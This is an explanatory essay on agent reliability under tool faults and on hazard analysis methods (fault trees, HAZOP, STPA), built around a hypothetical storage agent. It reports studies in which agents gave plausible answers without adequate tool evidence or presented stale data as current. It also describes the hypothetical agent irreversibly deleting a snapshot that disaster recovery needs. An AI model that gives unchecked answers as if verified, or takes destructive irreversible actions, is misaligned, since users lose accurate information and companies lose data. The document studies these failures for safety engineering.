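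The experiments covered two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model in three agent frameworks, the software that manages a model's plans and tool calls. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. In the first condition, the agent used its tools normally. In the second, a fault injector was connected but changed nothing, which showed that its presence alone did not affect the results. In the third, the injector introduced faults.

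The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 when faults occurred. Completion rates were still between 88% and 97%, depending on the model and framework, but the agents' answers were much worse. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because an agent cannot complete a task properly if the only suitable tool is permanently broken. An agent that reports the problem may also score poorly for task completion, even though most users would want that response.

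Iannillo and colleagues found that the agent gave a plausible answer without adequate evidence from its tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults. It did the same in 21 runs where the injector changed nothing, so the faults did not cause most of this behaviour. The behaviour is still worrying because these answers can look the same to a user as properly checked ones.

### Wrong answers that look normal

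*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared error messages, which at least indicate that something is wrong, with incorrect data that looks normal. Its program records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one tool response changed. Tool calls before the change return the same results as in the first run, so the researcher can see where the agent's behaviour starts to differ.

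One experiment tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best configuration passed 105 scenarios and the worst passed 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, access errors and similar tool failures, but only about 48% of those with wrong data that triggered no error.

In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five configurations still presented the figure as current, while the other two detected that it was outdated and gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

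Another fault made a tool return an empty result without an error. To pass, an agent had to treat this as missing information, but many took it as evidence that the answer was "no". The five configurations passed an average of 4.2 of these ten scenarios, and two of them passed only one each. The storage agent makes a similar mistake if it finds no recent use of a snapshot in the access log and concludes that nothing depends on it. The log is accurate, but it covers only normal operation.

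Mazumder and Lia then tried to improve the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from three out of ten to all ten. It passed only three or four of the ten stale-data scenarios, whichever remedy they used. A second request to an out-of-date database returns the same out-of-date answer, so the agent needs to notice the date or consult another source. Mazumder and Lia wrote the wrong-data scenarios themselves and describe the results as a hypothesis, but the explanation for the stale-data failures is convincing.

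### Actions that may already have happened

An agent can also lose contact with a tool just after sending it a request, such as an update to a customer's support ticket. The agent then doesn't know whether the update went through, so it may make the change twice if it tries again, or leave it unmade if it assumes success. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied how the software around an agent should handle this.

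A common protection is idempotency: repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. A service can achieve this by giving each action an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. Xu's full system also keeps a ledger, a permanent record of what the agent started and finished. After a crash, the system checks with the service whether an unfinished action took effect, a step called reconciliation.

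Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost responses, repeated requests and failures to write the records. The experiment used 96 stored responses from two language models and 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. On each platform, the main results were:

- In 200 pairs of a crash and a repeated request, the full system never repeated an action. Each of three simpler systems repeated it in 117 cases.
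- Without the ledger, all 170 completed actions in the relevant trials lacked a final record. The system recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full system.
- Without reconciliation, the system did not duplicate any of 100 actions interrupted by a crash, but it could not establish whether any of them had happened.

A system can therefore avoid repeating an action and still be unable to determine what it has done. The protection slowed the full system to about one-seventh of the simplest system's actions per second. The full system also marked an action as finished only when it had evidence, so it left 75 of 100 trials unresolved when the injector interfered with writing that evidence.

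Xu's preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the service was a small test database. The ledger would have helped the storage company establish exactly which snapshots the agent had deleted. It would not have flagged the deletions, because each happened once and as intended.

### Whether larger models cope better

Xu replayed the same stored responses in every configuration, so that experiment can't show whether a larger model would have behaved differently. Gupta and Iannillo's team both compared models, and neither found a benefit from the more expensive or larger one.

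GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash in Gupta's trials, and its success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower. Price is only a rough guide to a model's size, and the success rates include runs both with and without faults.

Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between versions of gpt-oss with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both lost about the same proportion of their normal score when tools failed. Of the runs with faults, the larger version finished 91.1% and the smaller one 95.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.2 percentage points in the larger model's favour to 9.3 in the smaller one's, so there may be no real difference.

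This result may be partly because a larger model cannot repair a tool that never works. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that how a framework handles errors matters more than model size, though they call their evidence suggestive. Mazumder and Lia found a large difference between models, but Gemini passed 96 scenarios with or without the ReAct design. The faults in their scenarios often tested whether a model noticed a suspicious answer, so the choice of model may matter more for such faults than for broken connections.

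The models that Gupta and Iannillo's team compared are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so progress in models could still improve fault handling. But the studies support testing fault handling separately, because a better score with working tools did not reliably mean a smaller loss with broken ones.

### Simulating the data-centre failure

In these fault-injection studies, the fault usually occurs while the agent is still working, so the agent can retry, use another tool or tell the user. The storage company's data centre fails seven months after the agent has finished. An experiment on that plan would therefore have to keep the changed system and inject the failure later:

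1. Create two test companies with identical inventories, access logs and tests. In one, the recovery procedure uses an old snapshot. In the other, it uses only the newer backups.
2. Ask the agent to cut the storage bill, without mentioning recovery. Let it finish, and record every document it opened.
3. Make the first region unavailable and run the recovery procedure in another region.
4. Count the run as harmful if the company cannot restore its data.
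5. Restore each company to its original state and repeat the failure without the agent's deletions, as a baseline.

The instruction in the second step matters because mentioning recovery would reveal the answer. In the SEAM experiments, a single sentence describing the hazard greatly reduced the harm agents caused.

At the failure rates used earlier (5% with the old snapshot and 60% without it), the tester would expect about 2 failures in 40 trials with the snapshot and 24 in 40 without it.

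Using two companies also separates an agent that finds the dependency from one that is simply cautious.

| Agent's behaviour | Company that needs the old snapshot | Company that does not | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes every old snapshot in both | Recovery usually fails | Saves money safely | It missed the dependency |
| Keeps every old snapshot in both | Recovery usually works | Saves no money | It was cautious |
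| Keeps only the snapshot that recovery needs | Recovery usually works and most of the saving remains | Saves money safely | It found the dependency |

The tester could then add a guard that sees only the agent's record, and later one that can also search the company's documents. If the agent never opens the recovery procedure, the record-only guard should treat both companies alike. Any improvement with the second guard would show how much searching helped. The tester should put the procedure among thousands of documents, because it would be easy to find in a folder of five.

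An agent might also notice that it is in a test, or find the procedure only because the test company is unusually tidy. Repeating the experiment with different companies and recovery procedures would reduce these problems. It would also show whether the agent had learned to look for dependencies in general or only to be careful with snapshots.

For a real company, the copy has to include the actual recovery procedure. If a tester builds the copy from the same inventory and log that the agent used, it will lack the dependency, and the simulated recovery will work. The software that the Ariane engineers used in place of the inertial units hid the fault in a similar way. Running the real procedure in an isolated region avoids this, because the fourth step will look for the old snapshot even if nobody remembers that it does.

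## Hazard analysis that starts from the harm

Hazard analysts often start with the harm, work out which conditions would make it possible, and then ask what might cause those conditions. They do this because nobody can list every event that might destroy a data centre, but the list of things a recovery needs is fairly short. As when measuring conditional harm, they do not need to know how likely the trigger is.

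Zou draws a related distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. The storage agent's model passed its tests because it was good at predicting what was likely to happen.

The analyst still has to pick the right harm. Someone who started from "the bill goes up" would never look at the recovery procedure.

### Fault trees and guide words

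Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s. An analyst writes the harm at the top of a page, asks how it could happen, writes the causes underneath and repeats the question for each cause. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them must occur, and with OR if any one is enough. A simplified tree for the storage company would read:

1. The company loses its data if the live copy is gone AND nobody can open a backup.
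2. Nobody can open a backup if the backups are damaged OR no login server is running.
3. No login server is running if the original is gone AND the recovery procedure cannot start a new one AND engineers cannot build one by hand.
4. The procedure cannot start a new one if the old snapshot is missing.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the harm. The loss of the data centre removes both the live copy and the original login server. One cut set therefore has three events: the data centre fails, the snapshot is missing, and the engineers fail to build a login server by hand. Once the agent has deleted the snapshot, the other two events are enough to cause the harm, and the engineers fail 60% of the time in this example. The analyst can see that the company has lost a layer of protection without estimating how likely the data centre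 is to fail.

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody writes down. The missing snapshot is in this tree only because the analyst asked what a new login server starts from.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, uses guide words to prompt such questions. It comes from the chemical industry. A small team goes through a design one step at a time and applies words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late" to each step. For the step "start the login server from the snapshot", the team might write:

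- No: the snapshot does not exist.
- Part of: the snapshot exists, but the key that decrypts it was in the lost data centre.
- Other than: the procedure starts a different snapshot, with an out-of-date list of users.
- Late: the snapshot takes two days to copy from another region.

The team starts with each deviation, in the middle of the chain of events, and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. What it finds depends heavily on which design it examines. A team that applied the same words to "delete the snapshot" would probably think about deleting too many snapshots or the wrong ones, and could finish without discussing recovery.

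### Harm without a broken part

On 21 November 1960, the engine of NASA's unmanned Mercury-Redstone 1 rocket shut down when the rocket was a few inches off the pad, even though every component worked. Two cables were supposed to pull out of the rocket in a fixed order as it rose. The cable that grounded the rocket electrically came out a fraction of a second too early, so the current returned by another path, through the relay for switching off the engine.

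Engineers call such a path a sneak circuit. To find others, they redraw the wiring as simple networks with power at the top and ground at the bottom, then look for a few basic shapes. An H shape is particularly suspect, because current can flow either way through its crossbar. Each shape has a list of questions, such as whether a switch could open before another one closes. Analysts have since applied similar methods to software. At Knight Capital, a path of this kind led from a reused flag to the old Power Peg function.

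ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, also covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a working camera can fail to distinguish a white lorry from bright sky. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and search for unknown ones using analysis, simulation and road tests.

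Developers can't show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Road tests alone are poor evidence of this for very rare scenarios because they would take too many miles. Engineers can sometimes find such scenarios faster by working back from a known weakness. For example, an engineer who knows that the camera struggles with pale objects against a pale background can list fog, snow-covered cars and white walls as possible hazards before a test car encounters them.

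### The storage plan under STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which can be applied in order to the storage example.

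The analyst begins with a loss, an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. In this case, the company permanently loses access to its data. The analyst then looks for hazards that could lead to that loss. In STPA, as Mylius explains, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss once outside conditions are bad enough. The hazard here is that the company cannot rebuild its service from what it has stored outside the data centre. Defining hazards this way suits unmodelled triggers well, because the analyst assumes that conditions will be bad without having to say what made them bad.

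In the second stage, the analyst draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, what they command, and what information comes back. The managers tell the agent to cut the bill. The agent sends delete commands to the storage service and gets back the inventory, the access log and the test results. The recovery engineers also send commands to the storage service, because they start servers from its snapshots. The diagram therefore shows two controllers using the same snapshots, but no line carrying information about the engineers' needs to the agent.

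In the third stage, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table lists them for the agent's command to delete a snapshot.

| How the command could be unsafe | What happens | Does it create the hazard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does not give it | Useless snapshots stay and the company pays for them | No |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent deletes a snapshot that the recovery procedure uses | Yes |
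| The agent gives it too early or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a snapshot before the engineers have switched the procedure to a newer one | Yes |
| The command continues for too long | A batch of deletions keeps running after an engineer has added one of the snapshots to the procedure | Yes |

In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why a sensible agent might do any of these things. The reasons are called loss scenarios, and the storage plan has several:

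- The agent treats the access log as a complete record of use, although it covers only normal running.
- The recovery engineers do not know that a clean-up is under way, so they never send the agent their procedure.
- The agent reads the procedure but does not recognise the snapshot, because the procedure uses an old name for it.
- An engineer changes the procedure between the agent's check and the deletion.
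- The engineers have tested the newer backups, but only while the original login server was running.

One requirement covers all five: nobody may delete a recovery resource until the company has tested a restore without it. Soteria could have enforced such a rule, but somebody had to think of it first. STPA gives the analyst a way to find it, provided the list of losses includes the data and the diagram includes the recovery engineers.

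If "recovery resource" means only a snapshot that somebody has labelled as one, the rule would not have protected the crucial snapshot. The company should treat every snapshot as a recovery resource until a restore has worked without it. The restore test must follow the written procedure and be more recent than the last change to it. If skilled engineers are allowed to improvise, they will build a login server by hand 40% of the time, and the restore will appear to work.

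This need not take hundreds of rehearsals, because the company can hide all the old snapshots from a test region and run one restore. If the restore fails, engineers can probably identify the missing snapshot from the error message. If the message doesn't help, they could find one needed snapshot among 400 by hiding half of the remaining candidates each time, which takes about nine more restores.

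However, a restore test covers only one use of the snapshots. If an intruder had been quietly corrupting the company's records for a year, every newer backup would pass the test but contain the damage, and the old snapshots might hold the only clean copies. An analyst who had listed "the company's records are wrong" as a separate loss might find this problem.

### From a requirement to an enforced rule

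An agent can misread or ignore a requirement written in ordinary language. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find the requirements and turning them into rules that a separate program enforces whenever the agent calls a tool.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment in an e-mail explaining the change. To find such problems in advance, the analyst lists everyone affected and what they value, then identifies the loss that would violate each value, such as a leak of private information for privacy. The resulting rules block a sequence of tool calls, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the user confirm it.

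For the storage agent, the program could block every permanent deletion that lacks a record of a suitable restore test. The agent could still list, compare and archive snapshots freely.

Doshi and colleagues checked a model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of events up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This was a feasibility test on a model, and the researchers had not yet built the program for real agents. They limit the proposal to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do.

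### How many hazards analysts find

The best direct comparison in this area is a small study by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. One person analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA, and another analysed it with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst works forwards from each component, asking how it could fail and tracing the effects. Teikari, in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, counts FMEA among the traditional methods, along with fault trees and HAZOP.

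The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. According to the paper's text, 13 were the same, which would leave nine that only the STPA analyst found and eight that only the FMEA analyst found. But the paper's detailed list matches those 13 FMEA hazards to just 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. By that list, there were 30 distinct hazards, of which the STPA analyst missed eight and the FMEA analyst missed 11.

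The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Counted the same way, the FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those, or 58%. If the STPA analyst found 58% of all hazards, the 22 that analyst found imply a total of about 38, of which both analysts missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, since an obscure hazard is hard to find by either method. Neither analyst found any hazard involving human error, though the system may have had few.

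Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference in the types of hazard each method uncovered, but the STPA analyst identified causes in more detail, including delayed signals between components. Only one analyst used each method, so it is unclear how much of any difference was due to the method rather than the analyst. Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more strongly, but Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing STPA carried them out.

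Individual analysts are not very reliable. In tests of STPA and two related methods, analysts' results agreed only weakly to moderately with a reference analysis and with their own results when they repeated the work. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, likewise found that participants did poorly on their own but that their combined results were significantly better. Experts who reviewed the supposed false alarms thought some might be real risks.

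It makes sense to have several people analyse a plan separately and then combine their lists. If each had an independent 40% chance of noticing the recovery procedure, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five people would notice it. Five people from the same storage team would do worse because they would tend to overlook the same things.

Mylius applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that an earlier outline of the safety argument had not made explicit. Mylius listed 18 hazards but did not measure how many the analysis missed. Mylius also describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for modest effort,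 although hindsight tends to make past incidents look easier to prevent.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is tedious, so people may want to give it to a language model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models did STPA tasks with high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Working from an existing analysis is easier than starting from a description of a company.

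Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes it harder to skip steps. For every command in the diagram, it creates a space for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe, and a language model has to fill each space or explain why that way does not apply. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but these counts do not show how many they missed. The language model also draws the diagram, so if it leaves out the recovery engineers, it can fill every space and still miss the snapshot.

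Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself, to see whether they would find the researchers' eight principles for running it safely. A strong pair of models found all eight, and a weaker pair found only three. In an early experiment, better instructions seemed to raise coverage of the principles to 100%, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers. Anyone testing a language model as an analyst should therefore repeat the test before trusting the result.

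Risk ratings are a weaker point. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Each model had to describe what could go wrong in a driving situation, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries would be and how easily the driver could avoid them. Under ISO 26262, these ratings determine a risk class, which sets how strict the later safety requirements must be.

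The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the risk class, with each class weighted equally. A few simple fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the ratings generally got worse. The share of cases that the models wrongly put in the lowest class, which has no special safety requirements, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

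Wu and colleagues consider the models better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but their results only partly support this. The models were nearly always right about who was in danger, but scored at most 0.2 out of 1 for explaining how the harm would come about in the given situation. They often left out details such as a slope or the distance to the car in front. Every case also involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and the models had this information from the start. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can discover a hazard nobody has mentioned.

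For now, a language model seems most useful as an extra analyst whose suggestions add to the combined list. It should not decide which hazards are minor enough to ignore.

### Protection against triggers nobody has named

Even a good team of analysts will miss some hazards, so it helps if a plan can tolerate the ones they miss. *Safe plan identification and verification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the problem of getting an AI system to find a safe plan for a limited task and letting the user confirm, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable. One refinement it mentions is low-impact planning, which means choosing plans that change little beyond the task itself.

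The simplest safeguard is to make each step reversible. Instead of deleting the snapshots, the agent could move them to a cheap archive. If the archive cost a tenth as much as ordinary storage, the company would keep 90% of the saving. The step must still be reversible after the trigger. An archive in the same data centre would be lost if the data centre were destroyed, and nobody could open an archive that requires a login while the login server was down. Grigorev's database snapshots were meant to make mistakes reversible, but AWS deleted them along with the database.

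A delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. System administrators sometimes switch off a machine that seems unused and wait for complaints, a practice called a "scream test". An ordinary 30-day wait would achieve almost nothing for the old snapshots. The data centre has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of failing in any given 30 days, so people are unlikely to notice that the snapshots are missing. But if the company rehearses its recovery every 90 days, and the agent hides the snapshots for 100 days before deleting them, at least one rehearsal will take place without them. Deleting the snapshots saves $2,000 a year, so the delay costs about $550 once. The length of a delay should depend on how often people use the item, including in rehearsals.

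Spare capacity protects against any event that raises demand or removes supply, whatever the cause. Suppose the company runs its service in two regions, each at 45% of capacity. If one fails, the other can take over at 90%. An agent looking for savings might notice that more than half of the servers' capacity is idle and remove enough servers to bring both regions up to 80%. If one region then failed, the other would face a load of 160% of its capacity and fail too. Spare capacity looks like waste in a usage log, so a cost-cutting agent is likely to remove it unless it has been told what the capacity is for.

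### When stopping is unsafe

Yudkowsky has also written about "abortable" plans, which people can, at any point, either undo or change so that they have little further effect. Stopping a plan is a weaker safeguard than undoing it. For example, the storage agent could safely stop deleting snapshots at any moment, but that wouldn't restore the ones it had already deleted.

A serious objection to relying on an abort is that stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving the login server to a new region, and an alarm triggers an abort after it has shut down the old copy but before it has started the new one. If the agent stops there, nobody can log in. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because its fallback after a collision was to pull over.

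Before every take-off, pilots calculate a decision speed for that aircraft, runway and load. Below that speed they can stop safely, and above it they continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway is left to stop. A planner could likewise decide in advance what "abort" means at each step. If the agent has to abort while both copies of the login server exist, it stops. Once the old copy is off, it either finishes the move or restarts the old copy, whichever is quicker. It would be better to start and test the new copy before shutting down the old one, so that stopping is safe throughout.

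This answers the objection for events that leave the planned abort working. But the planner checks the abort with the same world model as the rest of the plan, and an unmodelled event can break both the plan and the abort. If the alarm sounded because the old region was failing, the agent could not restart the old copy. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the abort fewer dependencies than the plan and by testing it with the old region switched off.
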